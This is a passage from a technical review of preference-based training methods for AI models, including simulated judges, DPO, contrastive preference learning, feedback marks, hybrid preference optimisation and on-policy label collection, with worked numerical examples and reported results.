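With human feedback, quality rose and then fell as training continued, a sign of over-optimisation. The judges with random reversals reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 judge agreed with people about as often as the group did, but training on its choices showed no over-optimisation, so a developer relying on it would have wrongly concluded that much longer training was safe. Dubois and colleagues suspect that people's inconsistency makes reward models less accurate and so contributes to over-optimisation.

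Feedback from the most realistic judges was not the best for training a model that people would use. People compared the policies trained on each kind of feedback with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Source of feedback for PPO | Win rate with people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Thirteen judges with random reversals | 43% |
| No feedback, imitation only | 44% |

The noisy judges helped predict how a method would behave with human feedback. Training with the consistent judge produced a better model than training with the noisy ones, but human feedback worked best.

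A simulated judge can also share people's biases. In AlpacaFarm, both human and simulated judges preferred longer answers, and best-of-16 selection increased the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Comparing a simulated judge's choices with people's cannot reveal a bias they share. Dubois and colleagues tested only simple instructions with single answers, and their judges were much more capable than the model they trained. A laboratory training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as a judge.

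More recent studies often rely on simulated judges for both training and evaluation, as Ackermann and colleagues did. The judges' findings also depend on the simulated environment. In Suh and colleagues' experiment with simulated users, model judges detected one assistant's weaknesses only when it talked to a more realistic user. The judges could already detect its failures, but the role-playing user had rarely said anything that would cause them.

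## Fine-tuning from a fixed record without sampling

Some methods, unlike RLHF, train the policy directly on a record of behaviour that people have already judged, so the policy doesn't have to act until training is over. If these methods work, they challenge premise 1, that improvement needs judgements of the policy's own behaviour.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the formula for π*, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Rearranged for the reward, as before, the formula is

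r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. The equation also works in the other direction. Any policy π that gives every answer some probability is the best policy for some reward, and the equation gives that reward except for the last term, which is too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a comparison have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. With y_w for the chosen answer and y_l for the rejected one, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(m), where

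m = β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as it does for a reward model, so the loss is

L(π) = − Σ log σ(m)

The sum runs over the recorded comparisons. Developers obtain all four probabilities by running the recorded answers through the policy and the imitation policy. They need no rollouts during training, no separate reward model and no value network.

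In the earlier two-output example, the imitation policy writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Suppose β is 0.5 and an annotator chose B. Before training, the two policies are identical, so m is 0, the predicted probability of the choice is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If an update raises B to 0.3 and lowers A to 0.7, the logarithms are 0.41 for B and −0.13 for A, m is 0.27, and the loss falls to 0.57. If 73 per cent of a large group of annotators choose B, the average loss is lowest when B has probability 0.65, which matches RLHF's best policy in that example.

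Each comparison changes the policy in proportion to σ(−m), the probability that the policy assigns to the wrong choice. In the example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.43 after the update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weight could cause the model to degenerate. They report that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at summarising and single-turn dialogue, and better at controlling the sentiment of text.

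In the standard form of DPO, people compare pairs of answers written by the imitation policy, so they judge the policy's own behaviour as it was before DPO training. Developers often prefer to reuse public comparisons of answers that other models wrote, in which case nobody has judged the policy's own answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these developers first fine-tune the policy on the chosen answers, so that it resembles the models that wrote them.

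The loss also does not depend directly on answers that nobody compared. Suppose the imitation policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the record compares only A and B, and 73 per cent of annotators choose B. With β = 0.5, these two policies fit the record equally well:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| First fitted policy | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
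| Second fitted policy | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The second policy has made the preferred answer less likely and mostly writes C, which nobody has judged. In a real network, changes to one answer affect others, so training may produce either kind of policy.

### Filtering and weighting the record

Other methods of the same period score the recorded behaviour and then clone it. Filtering keeps only the highest-scoring examples, as Jelley and colleagues did with the best 20 per cent of their policy's runs in *Bleeding Edge*. Weighting keeps every example but multiplies its cloning loss by exp(r/β). Of 100 answers from the imitation policy, 80 would be A and 20 would be B. With a score of 0 for A, a score of 1 for B and β = 0.5, the weights are 1 and 7.39, so the A answers count as 80 and the B answers as 148. Cloning the weighted record gives B a probability of 0.65, the same result as before.

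Weighting needs numerical scores, so developers who have only comparisons must fit a reward model first. A few examples with very large weights can also dominate training. Neither method directly uses what is wrong with a rejected answer, whereas DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability relative to that of the chosen answer.

For games and robots, developers can fit a reward model to people's choices between recorded clips, use it to score every recorded step, and then run a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for fixed records. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected crowdworkers' labels for this purpose on 30 tasks, covering about 15 million steps. They report that policies trained this way were competitive with those trained on carefully designed rewards. They also warn against replacing people with a program that labels clips using the true reward, because earlier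 research found that such labels often disagreed with human ones.

### When actions have consequences

The cancellation in DPO requires both answers to have the same prompt. But two clips of a robot generally start in different states, and the value of each action depends on how the environment responds. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) deals with both problems by changing the assumption about what judges compare.

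Christiano and colleagues had assumed that judges compare the total reward in each clip. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a goal, and neither of two clips gets that far, but in one the robot walks towards the goal and in the other it walks away. Both totals are zero, so the model predicts that judges will choose at random, although most people would prefer the first clip. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) assumes instead that judges compare regret, which is how much worse each action was than the best behaviour possible from that state, including everything that would have followed. The negative of regret is the optimal advantage, A*(s, a), and the model becomes

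P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ γᵗ A*(steps of clip 1) − Σ γᵗ A*(steps of clip 2) )

where γ is a number up to 1 that gives later steps less weight. This also removes the advantage of a lucky start, like the one in the earlier *Pong* example, because regret compares each action with what was possible from the same position.

The next step uses a known result about policies that are rewarded for keeping their actions varied as well as for doing the task. If α is the weight on variety, the best such policy satisfies

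A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

Hejna and colleagues can therefore replace the unknown advantages with the policy's own log-probabilities:

L(π) = − Σ log σ( α Σ γᵗ log π(a | s) over the chosen clip − α Σ γᵗ log π(a | s) over the rejected clip )

Training raises the probability of the actions in the chosen clip relative to those in the rejected one. It needs no reward model or simulator, and the loss does not include the transition rule. DPO is a special case in which each clip is one step long and both start in the same state. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) repeats the two reasons for the approach, that total reward describes people's preferences poorly and that reinforcement learning on a learned reward is computationally difficult.

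CPL doesn't need a simulator, but it assumes that its judges understand how the environment works. To compare regret, a judge has to know what the alternative actions would have led to. Most people can tell that a robot should not walk away from its goal, but a beginner watching two stretches of chess may not know which player gave up a winning position. If the judges don't understand the environment, CPL's model of their choices is wrong.

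### How well contrastive learning works

CPL finds the best policy if it has unlimited comparisons from judges who fit the assumption. With a finite record, as in DPO, many policies can fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected clip's sum by a number λ below 1. Suppose one policy gives the chosen and rejected clips sums of −1 and −2, and another gives them −11 and −12. Without λ, both policies have a loss of 0.31, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two sums. With λ = 0.5 the losses are 0.69 and 5.0, so training moves the policy towards the first, under which the recorded actions are more likely.

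The main tests used six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes per task from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learned a reward model and then applied reinforcement learning to the record. When the policies took camera images as input, the two methods were about equal with these comparisons, and CPL did better on four tasks when every pair of clips was compared. CPL also used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for the other method, and trained 1.6 times as fast. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps in the simulator.

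A program generated these preferences from the advantages estimated by another policy, which had trained partly in the simulator until it succeeded every time. The preferences therefore fitted CPL's assumption by design. Hejna and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 100 or 500 human preferences per dataset, which they used to train a model to predict people's choices and label many more pairs. On one dataset for a hopping robot, CPL scored 109, against 87 and 89 for the two reward-model methods. On one for a walking robot, CPL scored 48, against 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed fixed rules, so the choices did not reflect regret. CPL may therefore be sensitive to how people judge.

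### Good or bad instead of better or worse

Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, object to learning from preferences because the preferred clip in a pair may still show bad behaviour. If a robot drives through a hazard in both clips, a judge may prefer the one where it spends less time there, and training then makes the actions in that clip more likely relative to those in the other. They also object that randomly chosen pairs rarely isolate the behaviour a developer wants to correct.

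This is another effect of the missing zero point in the Bradley-Terry model. Comparisons with good behaviour can still show that both clips are poor, so the problem is most serious when the record contains few such comparisons. Even with absolute marks, the policy can avoid both bad options only if it has learned a third.

Feedback Manipulation Regularization (FMR), published in July 2026, uses marks on individual actions. A person watches a recorded demonstration and presses one key when the behaviour is good and another when it is bad. Each mark also applies to the preceding 600 milliseconds, because people take time to react, and repeated marks add up. The mark h is positive, negative or zero.

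The method turns each mark into a number τ for every action available in that state, which Poole and Lee call a temperature:

| Mark on the recorded action | τ for the recorded action | τ for the other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Good (h > 0) | 1 | bʰ |
| Bad (h < 0) | b⁻ʰ | 1 |
| None (h = 0) | 1 | 1 |

The constant b is 10 in most of the experiments. The target policy is found by dividing each action's probability by its τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 0.5 to driving ahead, 0.3 to left and 0.2 to right, and the recorded action is "ahead". One bad mark changes these to targets of 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36, and one good mark instead gives 0.91, 0.05 and 0.04.

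To move the policy towards this target, Poole and Lee begin with the KL divergence between the two and drop its normalising term. They then add what remains to the loss of any imitation method:

L(π) = imitation loss + w × average over recorded states of Σ π(a | s) log τ(s, a)

The weight w is usually 1. The penalty for a single bad mark is log 10 ≈ 2.3 times the probability the policy assigns to the marked action; for a single good mark, it is 2.3 times the total probability of all other actions.

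The imitation loss still favours copying the marked action. If a bad action is the only one recorded in some state, cloning alone pushes its probability towards 1. The combined loss is lowest when that probability is 0.43 with one bad mark, or 0.22 with two marks in quick succession. The marks make bad behaviour less likely but do not rule it out or identify a better action.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

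Poole and Lee tested the method on tasks adapted from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments that count unsafe actions. In two tasks, a robot had to reach a goal by a particular route, either diagonally through the middle or along two edges of the area. The robot could not sense the hazards placed beside each route. In three other tasks, a hopping, swimming or walking robot had to stay below a speed limit. Poole and Lee measured misaligned behaviour as the share of steps spent in a hazard or above the limit, and never gave the policy this measure as a reward.

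For each task, the policy learned from 10, 25 or 50 good demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones. In the navigation tasks, people recorded the demonstrations and a human evaluator marked the imperfect ones. In the speed tasks, trained policies provided the demonstrations and a program gave bad marks for speeding, so three of the five tasks used no human feedback.

The best results came from adding the marks to ReCOIL, an imitation method designed for records of mixed quality. With only 10 good demonstrations, the shares of misaligned steps were:

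| Task | Source of marks | ReCOIL alone | ReCOIL with FMR | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route through the middle | Person | 15.0% | 2.0% | 30.2% |
| Route along the edges | Person | 23.7% | 9.7% | 27.3% |
| Slow swimming | Program | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Slow hopping | Program | 15.7% | 6.6% | 7.1% |
| Slow walking | Program | 34.4% | 16.5% | 41.4% |

On the middle route, the share of episodes that reached the goal also rose, from 86 to 95 per cent. The largest reduction that Poole and Lee report for any imitation method was 98 per cent, on the swimming task, where ReCOIL alone already kept to the speed limit nearly all the time. On the two routes, where a person gave the marks, the largest reductions were 92 and 67 per cent.

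Poole and Lee produced the preferences for CPL by adding up the marks in each clip and counting the clip with the higher total as preferred. The comparison with CPL therefore does not directly test human preferences, and CPL received less detailed information than their own method. A method that treated the marks as rewards did worse than CPL on four of the five tasks in the table. CPL did better than ReCOIL with FMR on slow hopping when there were 25 or 50 good demonstrations.

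Part of the advantage also comes from ReCOIL. When Poole and Lee added the same marks to plain behavioural cloning, with 25 good demonstrations, the policy misbehaved less than CPL on the middle route and in slow walking, about as much on the edge route, and more in the other two tasks. In slow hopping it exceeded the limit on 20 per cent of steps, against 2 per cent for CPL. The marks clearly improved most of the imitation methods they were added to, but the evidence that they are better than comparisons is weaker.

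On the two routes, most of the improvement came from the bad marks, and removing the good ones made little difference. The method also needed many marks on these routes. With 50 good demonstrations and marks on only a fifth of the imperfect ones, the policy did little better than ReCOIL alone, while marking half of them came close to the full result. Poole and Lee suggest that annotators concentrate on the points where a demonstration starts to go wrong.

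### Comparisons that nobody made

DPO also needs two actions to compare in the same state, but a driving log contains only what one driver did. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) gets the second action from the policy being trained. It starts with a policy cloned from high-reward behaviour, whether or not it was safe, and a record of about 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. For each recorded state, the current policy generates another action. The method ranks this action below the recorded one if the run was safe, and above it if the run was unsafe. It then applies the DPO loss to the pair, and for safe runs it adds the behavioural cloning loss.

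Training needs no simulator because the policy never carries out the proposed actions. But nobody judges them either, and a proposed action can be safer than the one in a safe run, which makes the label false. Verma and colleagues found that the share of false labels fell only from about 70 to 62 per cent during training on one running task, and from about 54 to 38 per cent on a walking task. They rely on the cloning loss to limit the damage from false labels. Without it, DPO lowered the cost further, but the policy's performance at its original task fell sharply within 10,000 training steps.

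They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with programmed costs, where a normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. These are the averages over the 12 tasks:

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 |
| Cloned from the safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 |

PREFINE was safe on 11 of the tasks and finished training in about 1.5 hours, while two other methods took more than 10. It also earned more reward at a lower average cost than cloning the safe runs, so the unsafe runs and the policy's proposals probably helped. Verma and colleagues say that the policies keep expert-level performance, which is true of some tasks but not of the average. In one running task, the reward stayed at 0.93 while the cost fell from 8.04 to 0.13. In the BallRun task, the reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41.

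Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, make a similar assumption about which behaviour is better, but still let the policy act in the environment. They start with policies that play a game or control a simulated robot well, and use ten recorded episodes of the style that a particular group of people prefers. They train a reward model to score the recorded behaviour above the policy's own, then adjust its scores so that the policy is rewarded only for improving on its initial behaviour. The policy continues to train in the environment for a million steps, while its reward shifts gradually from the original task reward to the adjusted scores.

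This method still needs rollouts, since "offline" in the title refers to the ten recorded episodes. It did better than the alternatives on 17 of 21 tasks. In one running task, the demonstrator had a return of 125, and the final policy came within 1 point of this. Cloning the ten episodes fell 31 points short when starting from the trained policy and 126 points short when starting from scratch. The demonstrators in the robot tasks were other policies trained on differently weighted rewards, so these results show that the method can copy a style, but not that people prefer the outcome.

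### What the record must contain

Methods that train without rollouts can improve a policy, so premise 1 is false if it means that every improvement needs fresh judgements of the policy's own behaviour. They still need a record that contains the desired behaviour, at least in pieces. CPL outperformed cloning the runs with the highest true reward, which suggests that a policy can sometimes combine good actions from different runs. But comparisons and marks cannot show that an action is good if the record contains neither that action nor anything similar.

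In the navigation task, most of the imperfect demonstrations crossed the middle of the area, and few followed the edges. With 10 good demonstrations and marks on all the imperfect ones, the policy reached the goal 95 per cent of the time by the middle route and 71 per cent by the edges. Poole and Lee conclude that marks on imperfect demonstrations help only if those demonstrations have something in common with the wanted behaviour.

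Developers also need somewhere to test the result. Poole and Lee ran 50 episodes after every 10,000 training updates, or 5,000 episodes over a full run, and used one of the navigation tasks to choose their method's settings. Hejna and colleagues reported each method's highest average success over a window of eight saved versions, which they could find only by running the policies. Text models are easy to test because they can write answers for people to read. A team with only driving logs could train several policies with these methods, but would have to choose between them by their losses on recorded data. Such losses were a poor guide to behaviour in both the Playhouse and InstructGPT.

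## What fresh samples add

In most direct comparisons, direct preference optimisation (DPO) does worse than methods that let the policy write new answers during training, even when both start from the same human choices. The new answers could help for several reasons. They show what the policy now tends to write. If people judge them, they also add information about what people want. And if the policy controls a robot, its new behaviour reveals how the surroundings respond. Training methods combine these benefits differently:

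| Method | New behaviour from the policy | New human judgements | New information about the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed record | No | No | No |
| RLHF for summaries, fixed reward model | Yes | No | No |
| RLHF for summaries, repeated labelling | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot practice, fixed reward model | Yes | No | Yes |

Premise 1 is that improving a policy requires judgements of its own behaviour. Whether the evidence supports this depends on which of these columns accounts for the improvement.

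### Answers that the record does not cover

A record covers a policy if it contains enough of the answers that the policy would give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to explain why DPO falls behind. In their analysis, the imitation policy π_ref wrote the recorded answers. Global coverage means that there is a number C_global for which

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_global for every policy π, prompt x and answer y

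For any possible answer y, some policy always writes y, so the imitation policy must write every answer with a probability of at least 1/C_global. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token answers, so C_global is at least 2.5 billion even for answers that short.

Partial coverage requires the same kind of limit, C_near, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the imitation policy. C_near is never larger than C_global and can be much smaller. Let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the imitation policy's answers. For DPO, the learned reward is the one that the policy's probabilities imply. Song and colleagues prove that, up to a constant,

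shortfall of DPO ≤ C_global √ε

shortfall of RLHF ≤ C_near √ε

They also prove that DPO has no guarantee at all without global coverage.

RLHF can rely on the smaller number because its penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, an unchanged imitation policy scores at least −R and has no penalty. The best policy scores at most R before the penalty and must score at least as high as the unchanged policy after it, so its KL divergence cannot exceed 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 4.

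DPO lacks this limit. In the earlier example with three answers, the imitation policy wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and annotators compared only A and B. Their choices fixed how much more likely B should be than A but left C free, so two very different policies had the same loss:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fitted policy | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
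| Second fitted policy | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.0 |

Fresh samples show the difference between the two policies. Of 100 answers from the second policy, about 65 are C, which is 6.5 times as likely as under the imitation policy. A KL penalty averaged over these 100 answers is three times as large as for the first policy, even though nobody has judged C.

The proof uses an extreme version in which the imitation policy never writes C. Suppose the policy's implied scores for A and B are both 0.05 too low. Comparisons cannot reveal this error because the difference between the scores is still correct. With β = 0.5, the error multiplies both probabilities by exp(−0.1), or about 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 of probability goes to C. The KL penalty for writing C is infinite, so a tiny error in the implied scores leads to the worst possible value of the objective.

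RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model gave C an unlimited score. Song and colleagues consider an unlimited score unrealistic, because developers usually clip or rescale rewards. The contrast between the methods therefore depends on the reward model's scores being limited, while DPO's implied rewards are not. A limited score can still be wrong, and if the reward model overrates C in the first version of the example, RLHF will also make C more likely. Even a small KL divergence allows large changes in the probability of rare answers. A policy can raise an answer's probability from 0.0000045 to 0.1, a factor of about 22,000, while its KL divergence stays below 1.

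Moving probability to answers outside the record can be useful. Other researchers had noticed that DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected answers less likely, and Song and colleagues show how this can help. Suppose a short, a medium and a long answer each start with probability 1/3, and the network can only learn to favour longer or shorter answers. Annotators compare the short and medium answers and prefer the medium one. Training that makes the medium answer 2.7 times as likely as the short one also makes the long one 2.7 times as likely as the medium one. The probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both recorded answers have become less likely, which improves the policy if people prefer the long answer and makes it worse otherwise.

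### A penalty on unjudged answers

Song and colleagues use fresh samples to repair DPO. Their method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), maximises

− DPO loss − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the added penalty. Each update takes a batch of recorded comparisons for the first term. The current policy then writes new answers to recorded prompts, and the program estimates the second term from how likely each answer is under the current policy and the imitation policy. Nobody scores the new answers, so the method needs neither a reward model nor a value network.

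They tested HyPO on the Reddit summaries from the 2020 project, with GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per method.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The original DPO loss already compares the policy being trained with the imitation policy, but this evidently did not keep the two close. When the researchers trained for five passes through the data instead of one, HyPO also limited the further drift better than DPO. In a general chat test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

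These results count against a strict reading of premise 1, since the new answers improved the policy without being judged for quality. They were used only to measure how far the policy had moved. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PPO had reached higher win rates on the same summaries, so controlling the drift does not fully close the gap with PPO.

### Two routes to the same policy

The remaining gap is puzzling because, in theory, a reward model should not help. Swamy and colleagues compare RLHF, which fits a reward model first, with fitting the policy directly to people's choices, using an answer's log-probability as its score. The direct method is DPO without the imitation policy as a reference.

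Their first theorem assumes that both networks can represent exactly the same reward functions and that training always finds the best fit. It also replaces the penalty for leaving the imitation policy with a bonus for varied answers. Let π̂ be the policy that fits the choices best when log π̂ serves as the reward. Because the two networks can represent the same functions, log π̂ is also the best-fitting reward model. With the variety bonus, the best policy for any reward r gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r). For r = log π̂, that probability is π̂ itself, so training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as fitting one directly to the choices.

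A second theorem adds back the imitation policy and the KL penalty, but it requires the further assumption that the network can represent the policies that would be best among all possible policies. Neither result depends on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible answers.

This does not contradict the coverage results. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores, while Swamy and colleagues assume it can represent every reward the policy can imply, including unlimited ones. If the record contains nothing about C, both of their methods have the same set of equally good solutions.

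Scoring new answers with a reward model adds no information about what people want. With enough computing power, a developer could even work out the best policy for the reward model without drawing any samples.

### The same data and the same loss

To see where practice departs from the theory, Swamy and colleagues compared DPO with an on-policy method after removing most of the usual differences between them. They used the Reddit summaries and Pythia language models. The reward model started from the same imitation policy as DPO, with one extra layer, and learned from the same comparisons. For the on-policy method, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt and the reward model ranked them. The researchers paired the highest-ranked summary with the lowest-ranked one and trained the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss. They kept the other training settings the same, so only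 the data differed.

Training on the policy's own summaries did clearly better when GPT-4o judged the results. When both methods started from the imitation policy and used smaller and smaller parts of the original comparisons, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points. The on-policy method also improved a policy that had already been through DPO, without any new human feedback. The researchers ruled out extra training as the explanation by matching the number of updates and also trying a second pass of ordinary DPO. The result did not depend only on GPT-4o's judgments, because on-policy training also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are meant to optimise.

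Each on-policy stage used one batch of samples from the policy at the start of that stage. The experiment therefore does not measure the value of collecting new samples after every update, as in PPO.

### Rival explanations

Fresh samples may help because answers the policy is likely to write are more useful for training it. Swamy and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain how such answers help when their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and tested more specific explanations.

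| Explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh samples keep the policy closer to the imitation policy | Use the same form of penalty in both methods | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best policy easier to find | Add fresh samples for new prompts, nearly tripling the training set | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only comparisons between the imitation policy's own summaries | On-policy training still improved the DPO policy |
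| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Measure accuracy on familiar and new answers | Reward models did better on both |

They accept that drift contributes to the gap, but point out that online methods also perform better on tasks where staying close to the starting policy matters little. They compare extra samples to extra numbers filled in on a Sudoku puzzle that already has only one solution. The numbers are redundant, but they make the solution quicker to find. If extra samples help in this way, tripling the data should have helped. But the first batch may already have provided most of the benefit, so this test is weaker than the others.

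In the experiment with the imitation policy's own summaries, GPT-4o chose the better summary in each pair, and plain DPO on these choices did about as well as one round of on-policy training from the same starting point. Swamy and colleagues say this is unsurprising, since the on-policy method only replaced GPT-4o's labels with a reward model's. But the result suggests that part of the gap in the main experiment came from the original record, which contained summaries by many writers and models. A record of the policy's own answers seems to provide some of the benefit of fresh samples.

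In the accuracy tests, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices better than a policy used as a reward model, and DPO's version, with the imitation policy as reference, did worst. The models ranked in the same order when each had to pick the best of many new summaries. The researchers therefore favour the explanation that the ordinary reward model's advantage on new summaries comes from its advantage on familiar ones, even though all the models started from the same network and learned from the same data.

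### Judging is easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues propose that the networks differ because they have to learn things of different complexity. They call this difference a generation-verification gap. Swamy's thesis illustrates it with a maze. A network that rewards successful runs only has to recognise the exit, but one that chooses directions has to represent how far every square is from the exit, which gets more complicated as the maze grows. DPO treats the policy as a reward model, but this does not avoid the problem, because the probability of each next token must still reflect everything that could follow it.

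Large networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. If a simple reward model explains the comparisons, training will tend to find it. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct training would reach the same result if developers could restrict it to that smaller set, again assuming the networks can represent the solutions. They know of no convenient way to do this except by fitting a reward model first.

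When picking the best of several summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not clearly better. Judging summaries therefore does not seem to require as large a network as writing them.

The researchers also predicted that on-policy training would lose its advantage on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing one, and they tested two such tasks. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which required little planning. On-policy training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the second, the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary, measured by ROUGE-L. Scoring an answer this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. On-policy training gave no improvement, although there was still room for some, since another pass of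 DPO raised the score slightly.

Both results fit the prediction, but each has another possible explanation. A record can cover two-word summaries much more easily, so Song and colleagues' account also predicts a smaller gap for them. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model was not given the human summary for a new post, and it may have failed because the reward was nearly impossible to learn. A poor reward model would not help, whatever the difference between judging and producing.

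Another untested prediction is that, with unlimited comparisons, direct training should learn the best policy just as well and the gap should vanish. The gap showed no sign of shrinking as the researchers added data, which they take to mean that summarising needs far more comparisons than they had. They also expect a larger gap in long conversations and in tasks that require planning many actions, but tested neither. They describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it and do not claim to have ruled out the others.

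### Asking for judgements of the latest answers

Training gains information if people judge the policy's new answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compares learners that collect preferences on their latest answers with learners that only compare answers from the starting policy. It proves a lower limit on how much data every learner of the second kind needs in the worst case, and finds an exponential gap between the two kinds in how much extra data they need when coverage is poor. As the policy improves, it writes good answers more often, so the next round of comparisons covers them better.

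Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, measured how many labels this can save. They started with a Gemma model of 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each prompt led to one choice between two answers. They compared four ways of collecting those choices:

| Method | Source of the labelled answers | When the models change |
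|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy | After every 25,600 choices, with both models retrained from the start |
| Online RLHF | The latest policy | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed exploration | The latest policy, with a program selecting the pair | After every 64 choices |

In all four methods, the policy generates new answers while it learns from the reward model. Only the offline method collects no new labels on those answers, which makes the study more relevant to premise 1 than a comparison with DPO would be.

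The last method also tries to choose more useful pairs of answers to label. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in a pair will win. The program selects the pair on which their predictions vary most. If half of them give the first answer a 90 per cent chance and the other half give it 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16 and a label will show which half is right. If all of them give it 50 per cent, the variance is zero, and the program avoids the pair because the networks already agree. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

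The drawback of updating the policy this often was that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the basic update, an answer with a predicted 70 per cent chance of winning gets a training signal of 0.2, and the other answer gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number to both signals, which prevented the collapse without the slower learning rate otherwise needed.

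Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The paper reports that earlier work on selecting labels achieved gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. It also projects that a million choices would match a billion collected offline, but this projection extends two fitted curves far beyond the data, and nobody has tested it.

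A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all of these choices, rather than people. It followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so it had none of the cycles or changing standards that human annotators may have. The same model also judged the final policies, so a policy could have appeared to improve by learning to produce more of any kind of answer the model overrated. The experiment shows that fresh labels can greatly reduce the data needed when the judge behaves as the method assumes, but the reduction could be smaller with human judges.

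The researchers also tried updating the policy from fresh labels without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than their online method. The result agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that the same choices improve a policy more when they are used to train a reward model.

Collecting fresh labels from people takes time and money, so a reward model or another program often provides them instead. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise in which developers generate one batch of the policy's answers before training and mix it with existing data. *OffSeeker* (2026) presents DPO as a way for research agents to avoid online interaction altogether, but its developers first ran their imitation policy several times on each task. They paired its two best attempts with its two worst to make about 21,000 comparisons, so training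 used the policy's own behaviour without needing further rollouts.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* warns that relying too heavily on fresh data can make training unstable and cause a large drop in performance. On the order of training, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers seldom train on fresh answers first and old ones afterwards, since finishing on old answers brings back the mismatch that fresh ones were meant to remove.

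### When practice reveals something about the world

The argument that rollouts add no information holds for text because developers already know what happens after each token. A robot's developers usually don't know what will happen after each movement, so a rollout can teach the policy something even if nobody judges the rollout.

Swamy's thesis works out when imitation needs this kind of practice. One of its examples is a walk along a cliff, where one wrong step causes a fall and every remaining step then has a cost of 1. The expert never falls, so the record contains only safe steps. Suppose the walk has 20 steps, and a cloned policy steps off the edge at the first one with probability 0.2 but otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its error averaged over the expert's 20 positions is only 0.01, but its expected cost is about 0.2 × 20 = 4.

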